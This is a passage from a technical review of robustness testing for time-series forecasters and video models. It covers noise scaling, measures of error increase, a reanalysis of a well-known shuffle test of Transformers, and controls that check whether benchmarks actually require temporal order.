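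The form of the noise also affects how much noise a given setting adds. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) scales its noise to the signal's amplitude and draws it from one of three distributions. At the same setting, its uniform noise has 0.58 times the standard deviation of its Gaussian noise, while its Poisson noise has an average of 1 instead of 0 and so raises the whole signal. *Baguan-TS* uses one setting for both independent noise and the steps of a random walk. Because the steps accumulate, the random walk's standard deviation after 96 steps is 9.8 times that of the independent noise, and it is greatest at the last value, which persistence depends on. A larger error under the random walk therefore doesn't show that the correlation itself caused it.

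*Transformer Modeling for Both Scalability and Performance in Multivariate Time Series* (Lee and Clark, 2025) instead fixes the size of the noise and varies how much of the data it affects. On a dataset of electricity use, the error of the paper's model, DELTAformer, grew by about 6%, compared with 12% and 14% for two other transformers. This method suits intermittent faults, but a model can do well by picking out the values left clean, which is a different skill from averaging over noise that affects every step. Lee and Clark also warn that artificial noise may favour models with a restricted design like theirs.

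### Why equal alpha is not equal damage

Even with a single agreed scale, the same α can be mild for one variable and severe for another. The simplest example is a first-order autoregressive series, where each value is a fraction φ of the one before plus a random shock:

x(t) = φ x(t−1) + e(t)

If the series has a standard deviation of s, the shocks, which can't be predicted from past values, have a standard deviation of s√(1 − φ²). When φ is near 1, the series drifts far from its average in small steps, so the shocks are small compared with s.

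The best forecast one step ahead is φ times the last value. Its clean MSE is s²(1 − φ²), and noise in the last value adds φ²α²s². The relative error increase (the rise divided by the clean error) is therefore φ²α²/(1 − φ²). The table shows the results for α = 0.2, with the last column using the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes as the scale instead of s:

| φ | Noise as a multiple of the unpredictable part | Rise in MSE, scale s | Rise in MSE, scale of changes |
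|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 17% | 3.4% |
| 0.99 | 1.42 | 197% | 3.9% |

In every row, the forecaster multiplies the last value by φ and uses nothing else. On the scale s, its error barely changes in the first row but almost triples in the last. The forecaster does gain more from history for the third variable, but much of the gap comes from the size of the noise relative to the small shocks. Comparing only the raw increases in error could therefore overstate how much more the forecaster uses its history for that variable.

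The rise in error also depends on the forecast horizon. At φ = 0.99, it is 197% for a forecast one step ahead but 0.7% for one 96 steps ahead. The last value is little help in predicting that far ahead, and the error without noise is about 43 times that at one step. No single noise scale can equalise the damage at both horizons.

Test results on real data also vary by dataset. In *Signals, Concepts, and Laws*, which sets the noise at 0.3 standard deviations, DORIC's error ratio ranges from 1.05 on weather data to 1.17 on illness data, and FEDformer's ranges from 1.39 on weather to 1.53 on exchange rates. DORIC's ratio on exchange rates is only 1.09, its second lowest, although exchange rates move much like a random walk and, based on the autoregressive example, we would expect a large rise. The persistence of the data therefore can't fully explain how the ratios vary.

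Comparisons between models on one dataset are safer, because every model receives the same noise. *RouteTS* (2026) reports such a comparison on solar power data, with noise levels up to 0.8. On clean data, RouteTS and PhaseFormer have almost the same MSE, 0.186 and 0.192. At the highest noise level, RouteTS's MSE rises by 74% to 0.324, and PhaseFormer's rises by 344% to 0.853. The choice of scale cannot explain that gap, though it may affect its size. If the noise had been scaled to the step-to-step changes, both models would probably have received much less of it, and the gap might have been small.

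### Trends, outliers and flat signals

A long-term trend inflates the training-set standard deviation. Suppose electricity demand grows steadily from 100 to 200 units over the training period and also fluctuates within each day with a standard deviation of 5. The trend alone has a standard deviation of 28.9, which brings the total to 29.3. At α = 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 5.9, larger than that of the daily fluctuation. A researcher can avoid this by removing the trend before calculating s_j, or by calculating s_j from the step-to-step changes. A trend removed only for this calculation remains in the model's input, where the model may still use it.

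Outliers can inflate the scale even more. The values 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 have a standard deviation of 2. If a fault turns the 13 into 113, the standard deviation becomes 36. The median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their median, avoids this problem. It is 2 with or without the fault. *LaRA* (2026) explains that researchers usually multiply it by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation for Gaussian data. For such data, though, it estimates the spread less precisely than the standard deviation does.

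Some series need robust scaling because their jumps are so extreme. In *SHADE*, Weng and Liu (2026) forecast such series, including cryptocurrency prices, and model the jumps with distributions so heavy-tailed that the variance may not exist. If it doesn't, the sample standard deviation won't stabilise as more data are added, because a single extreme value can change it greatly. Weng and Liu therefore normalise each window by its median and median absolute deviation (MAD). To estimate how noisy the window is, they also calculate the MAD of the changes from one step to the next and, for seasonal series, from one season to the next. Comparing the MAD of the values with the MADs of these changes is also useful before a corruption test. If the values have a much larger MAD than the changes, noise scaled to the values can swamp the changes even at a moderate α.

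The median absolute deviation fails when more than half the values are identical. On a site where most days are dry, the median rainfall is zero and so is the median distance from it, so the rule adds no noise. Any measure of spread is also zero when a signal is flat, such as the position of a valve that stays closed throughout the window. The model would then seem not to rely on the variable, even though the variable was never corrupted. Researchers can set a minimum for s_j, such as the smallest change the sensor can record or a tenth of the training-set standard deviation. However, a minimum that is too high creates movements in a signal that has always been constant.

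### Counts, limits and categories

Gaussian noise can turn a count of 3 visits into 3.14, a value that never occurs in the training data. In *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, which covers tabular data rather than time series, Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) round noisy counts back to whole numbers. Rounding removes any noise smaller than 0.5, so for a count with a standard deviation of 1, noise at α = 0.2 changes only about 1% of the values. A model that relied heavily on the count would therefore look almost unaffected. Prakash R and colleagues increase the scale of the noise for such variables, which solves the problem but means that α no longer has the same meaning for every variable. The share of values that actually changed is therefore worth reporting alongside α.

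Running totals, such as steps walked since midnight, need different treatment because they can never go down. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Differential Stochastic Variational Inequalities with History-Dependent Responses and Transfer Learning*, add noise to the increments and then rebuild the total. Their system classifies an elderly person's health as healthy, weak or ill from simulated smartwatch, shoe-insole and medical data. They scale the noise by each feature's standard deviation over time, clip values to their permitted range, and leave discrete features and medical records unchanged.

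For one simulated user, accuracy was 97.3% without noise. It fell to 96.5% with independent noise of 0.5 standard deviations, and to 96.2% with drift at a setting of only 0.3. Combining several kinds of noise, chosen by feature type, cut it to 91.1%. These figures don't measure how much the system uses the discrete features or the medical records, since the researchers corrupted neither. They added noise both to the input and to the reference data from which the system estimates its responses, so this is not strictly a test of a fixed model with a corrupted input.

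Clipping can make the noise shift a variable's average level as well as add random variation. If relative humidity is at 100%, clipping removes the upward disturbances but keeps the downward ones, so the value falls on average by about 0.4 times the noise's standard deviation. One solution is to transform the variable to a scale without limits, add the noise there and transform it back, but values exactly at the limit still need a special rule.

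A yes/no variable can't be changed by a small amount, so the simplest approach is to replace some of its values with random draws that have the same proportion of yeses. If q is that proportion, the variable's variance is q(1 − q), and a replaced value differs from the original with probability 2q(1 − q). Replacing a share α²/2 of the values therefore gives the same mean squared change as Gaussian noise at level α would, which means replacing 2% of values at α = 0.2 and 32% at α = 0.8. This matches only the size of the change. If the variable records whether a shop is open, for example, random replacements create closures of a few minutes that never happen in reality.

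Prakash R and colleagues consider it less prudent to change categorical variables at all, partly because other variables depend on them. In their example, changing the season from summer to winter without changing the temperature produces a combination that does not appear in the data. In a forecasting model, it is often better to leave categorical variables intact and test them separately.

### Differences between people and linked variables

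When the data come from many people, the training-set standard deviation combines differences between people with changes within each person. Suppose that patients' average heart rates differ with a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute, while each patient's own rate varies with a standard deviation of 3. The pooled standard deviation is 10.4, so noise at α = 0.2 has a standard deviation of 2.1 beats per minute, which is 70% of each patient's own standard deviation. A test of temporal patterns should therefore scale the noise to the standard deviation within each person, perhaps averaged over people so that a very steady patient still gets some noise.

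The same applies to differences between places. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues calculate one standard deviation per variable across all their training simulations and all 2,500 points of the underground grid, so some of the variation in salinity must come from differences between points near the sea and points far from it. At a point where salinity hardly changes over time, noise set to even a small fraction of that standard deviation could be larger than all the changes that occur there.

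Noise drawn separately for each variable can also break the relationships between variables. Bińkowski and colleagues used data from a household's electricity meter, which include voltage, current and active power. Active power can't exceed voltage times current, so a household drawing 5 amperes at 240 volts can use at most 1.2 kilowatts. If noise lowers the current to 4 amperes and leaves the power at 1.2 kilowatts, the input is physically impossible. The model's error might then rise because of this contradiction and not because a temporal pattern was lost.

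Prakash R and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the noise the same correlations as the data. In their example, noise that raises inflation tends to lower unemployment. This works for roughly linear relationships, but it doesn't keep one variable equal to the exact product or sum of others. In those cases, the researcher should add noise to the component variables and recalculate the product or sum. Inputs derived from past values, such as a seven-day average, should also be recalculated, because otherwise the model can read the clean history from them.

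### When the model rescales its corrupted input

Many forecasting models standardise each window before reading it. They subtract the window's average, divide by its standard deviation, and convert the forecast back to the original units at the end. *EIDOS* describes doing the first part after the noise has gone in, with statistics from the noisy window. Since independent noise raises the variance from s² to s²(1 + α²), the original signal shrinks by a factor of 1/√(1 + α²):

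| α | Size of the original signal after rescaling | Size of the noise after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

At α = 0.8, the model therefore receives the noise plus a daily cycle 22% smaller than usual. This makes no difference for a linear model, because converting the forecast back with the noisy statistics enlarges it by the same factor. A nonlinear model may treat a small cycle differently from a large one. And if the software converts the forecast back with the clean statistics, even a perfect forecast of the cycle will be 22% too small.

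Occasional spikes shrink the signal much more than steady noise does. *EIDOS* also tests spikes of eight standard deviations, randomly up or down, that hit each step with a probability of up to 0.2. At that rate, they add 12.8 times the original variance, and rescaling shrinks the signal to 0.27 of its original size. EIDOS's error rose to about 1.7 times its value on clean input, while its rivals' errors more than doubled. Some of that difference may come from how well each model handles a shrunken signal rather than how well it recognises patterns among spikes.

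A control can separate the effect of shrinking the input from the effect of adding noise. The researcher standardises the clean window, multiplies it by 0.78, gives it to the model without noise, and divides the forecast by 0.78. Any rise in error then comes from the shrinkage alone. Rescaling also keeps the input's overall spread at its training level, so the noisy windows stay closer to the training data than they would without it.

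Rescaling can also distort the score. Tan and colleagues added noise to whole synthetic series, including the targets, and measured each model's error against both the noisy values and the clean signal. A tenfold increase in noise should increase the best possible error against the noisy values tenfold. That error rose roughly tenfold between 20 dB and 10 dB, but only from 0.589 to 1.005 between 0 dB and −10 dB, probably because each series was standardised after the noise was added, so the units grew with the noise.

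Over the same range, the error of an older transformer called Autoformer against the clean signal rose from about 0.52 to 0.71 as a fraction of the signal's variance. The error itself fell from 0.260 to 0.065, but only because the signal's share of the total variance fell from a half to an eleventh. Scoring every forecast in the original units prevents this misleading drop.

### Remedies and what they cost

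The simplest safeguard is to run the test with several scales, such as the training-set standard deviation, the standard deviation within the window and the standard deviation of the changes, and report all the results together. If one model's error rises more than another's on all three, the ranking does not depend on which of them is used. If the ranking changes, the models probably differ in which timescales they use, and a test with only one scale would not show this. Three scales at five noise levels require fifteen evaluations per model. They also give a researcher more chances to pick the most flattering result, so it helps to name the main scale in advance.

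A more principled option is to match the noise to each variable's unpredictable variation. The researcher fits a simple forecasting model to each variable's training data and uses the standard deviation of its one-step errors as s_j. In the autoregressive example, α = 0.2 then raises the MSE by 1.0%, 3.2% and 3.9% for the three values of φ, instead of by 1.3%, 17% and 197%. The result depends on the simple model, however. If the model misses a weekly cycle, that cycle will add to its errors and the noise will be too strong. A very regular signal leaves almost no error, so it would get almost no noise. Even if the noise damages one-step forecasts equally across variables, the damage may differ at longer horizons.

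The researcher can also choose the noise so that it raises a reference forecast's error by the same percentage on every variable at the horizon of interest. If the reference is persistence, the researcher can calculate the noise directly, because the expected MSE rises by exactly the noise variance. For example, if persistence has an MSE of 4 on a variable, noise with a variance of 0.8 (a standard deviation of 0.89) raises it by 20%. If the tested model's error also rises by about 20% on every variable, the model responds to noise much as persistence does. A much smaller rise on a variable suggests that the model averages over more of the window or ignores that variable.

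The weakness of this method is that the reference determines what counts as equal. Noise calibrated on persistence may do unequal damage to a seasonal repeat. Persistence already has a large error on a strongly seasonal variable, so calibrating on it adds a lot of noise. On synthetic data, the best possible forecast can serve as the reference. A trained network would be a poor substitute. In Tan and colleagues' results on a random walk, where persistence is optimal, persistence had an MSE of 5.4 and the trained network TSMixer had 84.5. Calibrating on a reference that far from the optimum would add far too much noise.

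Finally, the researcher can corrupt one variable at a time. This shows which variables a rise in error comes from and prevents one badly scaled variable from dominating the total. It doesn't make the variables comparable with each other, since each still has its own s_j. It also takes many runs, because a dataset with 300 variables needs 300 at every noise level. And it can miss reliance on information that several variables share, just as corrupting one driving grid at a time can miss reliance on history. The researcher should therefore also corrupt closely related variables together.

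## Measuring the rise in error and comparing models

The test gives each model two errors, one on clean input and one on corrupted input. To compare models, a researcher has to turn each pair into a single number, and the usual ways of doing so can lead to different conclusions about which model the corruption affected more.

### Four measures of the same rise

E₀ is a model's error on clean input, E₁ is its error on corrupted input, and Eₘ is the error of the mean forecast on the same clean windows.

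- Absolute increase: E₁ − E₀
- Ratio: E₁/E₀
- Relative error increase: (E₁ − E₀)/E₀, which is the ratio minus 1
- Share of skill lost: (E₁ − E₀)/(Eₘ − E₀)

The gap Eₘ − E₀ is the model's skill, or how much it gains over a forecast that uses only the level. The share of skill lost is 100% when the corrupted model does no better than the mean forecast. Here are two invented models, with a mean forecast error of 1.0:

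| Model | Clean error | Corrupted error | Absolute increase | Ratio | Relative increase | Share of skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 50% | 6% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 25% | 17% |

Model A's relative increase in error is twice B's, but B loses almost three times as large a share of its skill. Someone who uses A's forecasts may care that their errors grow by half. But A's relative increase is large mainly because its original error was so small, so the absolute increase and the share of skill lost are better guides to how much each model relies on temporal patterns.

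Sometimes all three measures rank two models the same way. If the more accurate model has the smaller relative increase in error, it also has the smaller absolute increase and loses the smaller share of its skill. If it loses the larger share of its skill, both its absolute and relative increases are also larger. The measures can disagree only when the more accurate model has the larger relative increase but loses the smaller share of its skill. A reader therefore needs the models' errors on uncorrupted input as well as the ratios that *EIDOS* and *Signals, Concepts, and Laws* use to compare robustness.

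The ratio also depends on whether the errors are squared. *Adaptive Nonlinear Vector Autoregression* (2025), which forecasts noisy chaotic series, reports the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE. At a horizon of 100 steps, the RMSE is about 0.325 with a noise setting of 0.1 and 0.617 with a setting of 0.3. The ratio of these errors is 1.9, but the ratio of the MSEs would be about 3.6.

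### Small clean errors and large ratios

The measures also disagree for real models. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasters on input with simulated faults, such as a drifting sensor or a change of trend during which readings go missing. Each model forecast the same windows with and without the fault, and the targets stayed clean. On average, MSE rose by 21.1 for N-BEATS, a neural network, and by 23.2 for FEDformer. But the average ratio was 54.6 for N-BEATS and only 22.6 for FEDformer, because N-BEATS had a lower clean error (0.449 against 1.072). The paper notes this problem and reports the measures side by side.

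One of the main findings of *TS-Fault* depends on whether the rise in error is measured as a ratio or as an absolute increase. *TS-Fault* reports a rank correlation of −0.544 between accuracy on clean data and robustness, and concludes that the most accurate models tend to be the most fragile. It ranks robustness by the median relative increase, which divides by the clean error, so a more accurate model gets a worse rank for the same absolute rise. Recalculating the correlation from the published averages gives −0.48 if the models are ranked by ratio, but 0.04 if they are ranked by absolute increase. The apparent trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore comes largely from dividing by the clean error. The finding that three large pretrained models were the most fragile is better supported, since they had both the largest ratios and the largest absolute increases.

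Persistence's rank depends heavily on how the rise in error is measured. It had the worst clean error of all 21 models and came fourth in the study's robustness ranking, but it would come 18th by average absolute increase. Two of the four kinds of fault typically left its error unchanged, which kept its median increase low, while the other two raised its error enormously.

### Error against the observations and against the signal

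Clean error has two parts. If the observed future value y is a signal x plus independent noise with variance σ², then on average:

(error against y) = (error against x) + σ²

No forecast can remove σ², the unpredictable part of the error. With real data, a researcher can only measure the error against the observations y, so σ² is always in the denominator of the relative increase. Suppose a corruption doubles the error against the signal from 0.02 to 0.04. If σ² = 1, the error against y rises from 1.02 to 1.04, only about 2%. The absolute increase is 0.02 in both cases. The share of skill lost is also unaffected, because σ² adds equally to E₀, E₁ and Eₘ and cancels out.

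In the synthetic tests by Tan and colleagues, 14 of 15 models had almost the same error against the observations at −10 dB, between 1.03 and 1.09. The same 14 models' errors against the signal ranged from 0.025 for TimesNet to 0.082 for PatchTST. Error against the observations alone would not have shown that TimesNet recovered the signal more than three times as accurately as PatchTST.

Measuring error against the signal can make ratios even less stable, because a good model's error may be close to zero. PaiFilter's MSE was 0.0000024 without noise and 0.0007 against the signal at 20 dB, about 290 times as large. Autoformer's error fell from 0.185 to 0.112, so it would look far more robust by this ratio, although its error at 20 dB was still 160 times PaiFilter's. The models were trained on the noisy series, so this was not a test of fixed models on corrupted input, but the ratio has the same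 problem in both cases.

### Scores with a chance level

For classifiers, the equivalent of the mean forecast is random guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. A percentage fall in the full AUC therefore understates how much of the classifier's advantage over guessing is lost. *Large language models surpass domain-specific architectures for antepartum electronic fetal monitoring analysis* reports that shuffling cut its convolutional network's AUC by 18.1%, from 0.824 to 0.675. If AUC is measured from 0.5, that fall is 46%, and the standalone embedding's fall of 2.0% becomes 5%. A classifier that starts near chance can lose only a little AUC, even if shuffling reduces it to guessing.

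### Zeng and colleagues' shuffle test

Denominators and chance levels both matter for interpreting a well-known test of Transformers, the family of neural networks behind most language models. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) argued that Transformers handle time order poorly. Self-attention, their central operation, turns each time step into a weighted average over all the steps, with weights that depend on the steps' contents. Reordering the steps therefore reorders the outputs but doesn't change their values. Transformers need extra inputs, called positional encodings, to mark each step's position, and Zeng and colleagues suspected that these don't fully make up for self-attention's insensitivity to order.

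Their alternative, called Linear, computes each future value as a weighted sum of the past values:

ŷ = Wx

Here x holds the L past values of one variable, and W is a table of learned weights with one row for each future step and one column for each past step. W encodes the order of the past values because each position has its own weight.

Zeng and colleagues compared Linear with three Transformers on two datasets, Exchange-Rate, which contains daily exchange rates for eight countries, and ETTh1, the hourly version of ETTm1. They ran each model on the original windows, on shuffled windows, and on windows with their halves swapped. They altered the windows before the models added position information. Each cell below gives the MSE on the original windows and, in brackets, how much it changed after the shuffle and after the swap, based on averages over five runs.

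| Dataset and horizon | Linear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange-Rate, 96 | 0.080 (+66%, +111%) | 0.161 (−1%, +1%) | 0.152 (+4%, +5%) | 0.952 (+5%, +1%) |
| Exchange-Rate, 192 | 0.162 (+28%, +50%) | 0.274 (0%, 0%) | 0.278 (−3%, 0%) | 1.012 (+1%, 0%) |
| Exchange-Rate, 336 | 0.286 (+12%, +21%) | 0.439 (0%, 0%) | 0.435 (−1%, 0%) | 1.177 (0%, 0%) |
| Exchange-Rate, 720 | 0.806 (+2%, +4%) | 1.122 (0%, 0%) | 1.113 (0%, 0%) | 1.198 (+1%, 0%) |
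| ETTh1, 96 | 0.395 (+109%, +9%) | 0.376 (+100%, +8%) | 0.455 (+84%, +1%) | 0.974 (0%, 0%) |
| ETTh1, 192 | 0.447 (+84%, +5%) | 0.419 (+74%, +4%) | 0.486 (+59%, +1%) | 1.233 (0%, 0%) |
| ETTh1, 336 | 0.490 (+68%, +3%) | 0.447 (+65%, +1%) | 0.496 (+52%, 0%) | 1.693 (0%, 0%) |
| ETTh1, 720 | 0.520 (+63%, +2%) | 0.468 (+54%, 0%) | 0.525 (+33%, 0%) | 2.720 (0%, 0%) |

Averaged over the four horizons, shuffling raised Linear's error by 27% on Exchange-Rate and 81% on ETTh1. FEDformer's error changed by −0.1% and 73%, Autoformer's by 0.1% and 57%, and Informer's by 2% and −0.1%. The paper's own averages for Informer appear to be swapped between the two datasets. Because Linear's error rose the most in every case, Zeng and colleagues concluded that existing Transformers do not preserve temporal order well.

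#### What the ETTh1 results show

The ETTh1 results don't support that conclusion for Transformers in general. Shuffling the input doubled FEDformer's error at horizon 96, and on clean input FEDformer was more accurate than Linear at every horizon. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that FEDformer and Autoformer extract some temporal information from this dataset, and attribute this to components designed specifically for trends and cycles.

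Exchanging the halves raised the error only slightly on ETTh1, probably because of the daily cycle. If the window is 96 hours long, the usual length for these Transformers, each half covers exactly two days, so the cycle stays aligned after the exchange. The models seem to rely on the time of day but not on the order of the days. They don't depend much on the last value either, since the exchange replaces it with one from two days earlier.

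#### What Linear lost on Exchange-Rate

On Exchange-Rate, Linear's rise in error may come entirely from the displacement of the last value. In the same paper, persistence, which simply repeats the last value, has an MSE of 0.081 at horizon 96, compared with 0.080 for Linear, and the two stay close at the longer horizons.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose exchange rates follow a random walk whose steps have variance v. The persistence forecast's expected squared error is hv at h steps ahead, which averages to v(H + 1)/2 over a horizon of H steps. Exchanging the halves of a 96-step window makes the last value 48 steps out of date and adds 48v. The expected relative increase for persistence is therefore 96/(H + 1):

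| Horizon | Persistence on a random walk | Linear on Exchange-Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 99% | 111% |
| 192 | 50% | 50% |
| 336 | 28% | 21% |
| 720 | 13% | 4% |

The match is close at the two shorter horizons. Linear relied on order, but apparently only to identify the most recent values.

FEDformer and Autoformer ignored order on Exchange-Rate, which made them less accurate. Linear had a lower error on shuffled input than either of them had on clean input, at every horizon. For a random walk and a 96-step window, forecasting the window's mean would give an error at horizon 96 about 65% above persistence's, or roughly 0.13. FEDformer and Autoformer did worse than that, so by this estimate they had no skill for shuffling to remove, whereas Linear had some and lost almost all of it. But the ETTh1 results show that the same two designs can learn to use order, so their failure on Exchange-Rate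 does not show that Transformers cannot learn to use it.

#### Informer's high clean error

Informer's stable error is even weaker evidence. If the data are standardised and the test period resembles the training period, always predicting the training average gives an MSE of about 1. Informer's MSE on uncorrupted ETTh1 input was 0.974 at the shortest horizon and 2.720 at the longest, so it had little or no forecasting skill that shuffling could remove.

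Informer also did unusually poorly in this run at the longest horizon. The same paper's main comparison, which takes its Informer results from earlier work, gives an error of 1.181. When Zeng and colleagues removed Informer's positional encodings on a road-traffic dataset, its error at horizon 96 rose from 0.719 to 1.035, which suggests that it did use position on that dataset.

#### Later Transformers

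More recent Transformers have done better. *tsGT* (2024) presents one that beats DLinear, a variant of Linear, and loses much of its accuracy when its input is shuffled. This counters the claim that Transformers ignore order, though a model that copied the last value would also do badly on shuffled input. Across six datasets in *TS-Fault*, two newer Transformers, iTransformer and PatchTST, had errors of 0.529 and 0.551 on clean input, close to the 0.540 and 0.562 of NLinear and DLinear. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) applied the same shuffles to forecasters built from language models and found them no more vulnerable than simplified versions without the language model.

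### Separating a real difference from chance

#### Shared noise draws and several seeds

Every model in a comparison should receive exactly the same corrupted windows, because otherwise one model may get harsher noise than another. For example, the measured rise in error for each of two models might have a standard deviation of 0.02 across noise draws, with a correlation of 0.8 between the rises when the models share draws. The difference between the rises would then have a standard deviation of 0.013 with shared draws and 0.028 with separate draws, so separate draws would need five times as many repeats for the same precision.

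Repeating the draws doesn't account for chance in training. Two copies of a network whose starting weights come from different random seeds can learn to use the input differently. *ETH-TraceBench* (2026) shows how much this can matter for a Transformer that classifies Ethereum transactions from their sequence of events. On a task about decentralised exchanges, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.943 with the events in order and 0.953 with them shuffled. Resampling the transactions gave a 95% interval of −0.0108 to −0.0096 for the difference (ordered minus shuffled).

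That interval favors shuffling, but it comes from resampling transactions, so it measures only how much the result depends on the test cases, not how much it would change if the models were trained again. The scores also varied across three training seeds, with standard deviations of 0.005 for the ordered events and 0.012 for the shuffled ones. If the seeds are independent, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero. The study sensibly concludes only that it found no consistent benefit from the true order.

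Odd results can also be hard to interpret without repeated runs. Tan and colleagues report no error bars, on the grounds that their synthetic patterns are deterministic. But training and noise are still random, so it is unclear whether Autoformer really has lower error with noise than without it.

#### Overlapping windows

Forecasting tests usually move the window forward one step at a time, so neighbouring windows contain nearly the same data. With a 96-step input and a 96-step horizon, a test period of 3,000 steps gives 2,809 windows, but only 15 that share no values. Treating all 2,809 as independent could make the standard error up to 14 times too small.

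A block bootstrap deals with this by resampling long stretches of windows together:

1. For each window, calculate the rise in error for both models, and take the difference.
2. Divide these differences, in time order, into blocks at least as long as the input and the horizon combined.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the sample is as long as the original, and record its average.
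4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

With only about 15 blocks, the interval will be rough, and the best remedy is a longer test period. *Adaptive Nonlinear Vector Autoregression* instead reports the standard deviation of the errors over overlapping windows, which measures how much the errors vary between windows rather than how uncertain their average is. Its errors were very similar across three separate draws of the noise, which is better evidence that the results are stable.

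#### A curve over noise levels

Testing at a single noise level can hide differences in how models respond. For a forecast that is a weighted sum of past values, with weights w₁ to w_L, noise at level α on a variable with scale s raises the expected MSE by:

α²s²(w₁² + … + w_L²)

The rise is therefore a straight line when plotted against α². If the curve bends away from that line, the model responds nonlinearly to the noise. If two models' curves cross, which one looks more robust in a test at a single noise level depends on the level chosen.

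A flat error curve doesn't by itself show that a model ignores its history. In *TS-Fault*, the average error of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, was 0.77 under the mildest faults and 0.79 under the most severe, while the error of the persistence forecast rose from 12.2 to 283.6. An LSTM keeps its internal values within a fixed range, so an extreme input can't move its forecast very far, which would explain the flat curve. Its error on clean inputs ranked 14th out of 21, so it may also have had less skill to lose than most.

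#### A test for deterioration

In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) base a formal test on the curve for a language model that labels data. They run the model five times at each noise level, fit a straight line to the scores, and use a one-sided t-test to check whether performance falls as noise increases. The same method can be applied to a forecaster by testing whether error rises.

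Performance fell significantly on all four text datasets. On tables of numbers, it fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 regression tasks, counting a task if either of two kinds of noise had a significant effect. With two tests per task at the 5% level, chance would produce at most about 14 false alarms on average among the 138 classification tasks, so most of the 49 effects are probably real.

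The other 89 tasks are harder to interpret. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that the model may be relying on shortcuts or memorised associations on these tasks. But five repeats may be too few to detect a small decline, and accuracy can't fall much if it is already close to chance. Median accuracy on clean test data was 0.618 for the tasks with no detected decline and 0.691 for the rest, which fits the explanation that accuracy was already close to chance, although the interval for the difference includes zero.

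They also use the chance level to explain a difference between text datasets. Over the full range of noise, the fitted line fell by 0.21 on IMDB, where guessing between two labels gives an accuracy of 0.5, and by 0.41 on Yelp, where guessing among five gives 0.2. The chance level can't be the whole explanation, because SST-2 also has two labels and its line fell by 0.42. IMDB's reviews are long, and they probably repeat the same opinion often enough for the model to classify them correctly even when some words are damaged.

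A straight-line fit can miss a decline in performance that levels off or reverses, as Khomiakov and Frellsen note. A rank correlation between noise level and error requires only that error tends to rise. For example, TCN, a convolutional forecaster in *TS-Fault*, had average errors of 1.29, 2.93, 8.16, 14.1 and 10.5 at the five severity levels. The rank correlation is 0.9, and only 5 of the 120 possible orderings give a value at least that high. The drop in error at the highest severity may be chance, since each combination of dataset, fault and severity had only 20 windows.

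#### A fixed error scale

All these comparisons need errors in the same units at every noise level, so the researcher should calculate the scale once from clean training data or score every forecast in the original units. The mean forecast's error, Eₘ, should also come from clean windows and stay fixed. If it rose with the noise, the model's skill would seem to grow, and the share of skill lost would be too small.

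## Checking that the task needs temporal order

When shuffling barely changes a model's score, the model may be ignoring order, or the test may contain few questions that need it. Suppose a share p of the questions need order, and shuffling cuts accuracy on those questions from a to the guessing rate c. Overall accuracy then falls by p(a − c). If 9% of the questions need order and each has four options, even a model that answers all of them correctly from ordered input loses only 0.09 × (1 − 0.25), or about 7 percentage points. A model that started at 80% overall would keep 92% of its score.

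In a real video benchmark, as few as 9% of the questions may depend on the order of the frames. In *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025) used two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to sort the questions in seven widely used benchmarks. They set aside the questions that both models answered correctly without the video, and those that both answered correctly with the frames in order and again after each of two shuffles. They called a question temporal if either model answered it correctly with ordered frames but not with shuffled ones. The share of temporal questions ranged from 9% to 23% across the benchmarks.

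These shares are rough because they depend on what two models could do. A question that needs order but was too hard for both models went into a leftover category, which held 19% to 47% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. A lucky guess before the shuffle followed by a wrong answer after it could make any question look temporal. Sorting can also leave very few questions. On EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person videos, Feng and colleagues conclude that one model has a weaker grasp of time than another, but the stronger model answered only four more questions correctly, 21 out of 45 against 17.

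### Four controls

Researchers can check a test by taking away more and more of the input, or by building questions that only order can answer. Each control has a counterpart in forecasting:

| Control | For video questions | For forecasting | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No input | The question and its options, without frames | The average of the training data | The task doesn't need the recording |
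| Single time step | One frame | Persistence | The task doesn't need history |
| Unordered input | Shuffled frames | The mean forecast, or a model that receives the values sorted by size | The task doesn't need the order given |
| Pairs that differ only in order | A video and its reversal, with one question but two different answers | 1, 2, 3, 4 followed by 5, and 4, 3, 2, 1 followed by 0 | The model uses order |

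On exchange rates, persistence (repeating the last value) does about as well as the Linear model of Zeng and colleagues, so a model has little to gain on that dataset from using anything but the last value.

The first three controls work best with a strong model. A weak model may fail when given a single frame, even if a stronger model could do the task from that frame. The task would then seem to need more of the video than it does.

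### The controls on 115 video benchmarks

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) applied such controls to 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, with up to 300 questions from each. Models first received only the answer options, then the question as well, then other questions from the same benchmark with their answers. Next they received a single frame or written captions of the frames, and finally either shuffled frames or one continuous tenth of the video. A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where accuracy comes within 5 points of a reference model's score with frames from the full video in order. The reference model is usually Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

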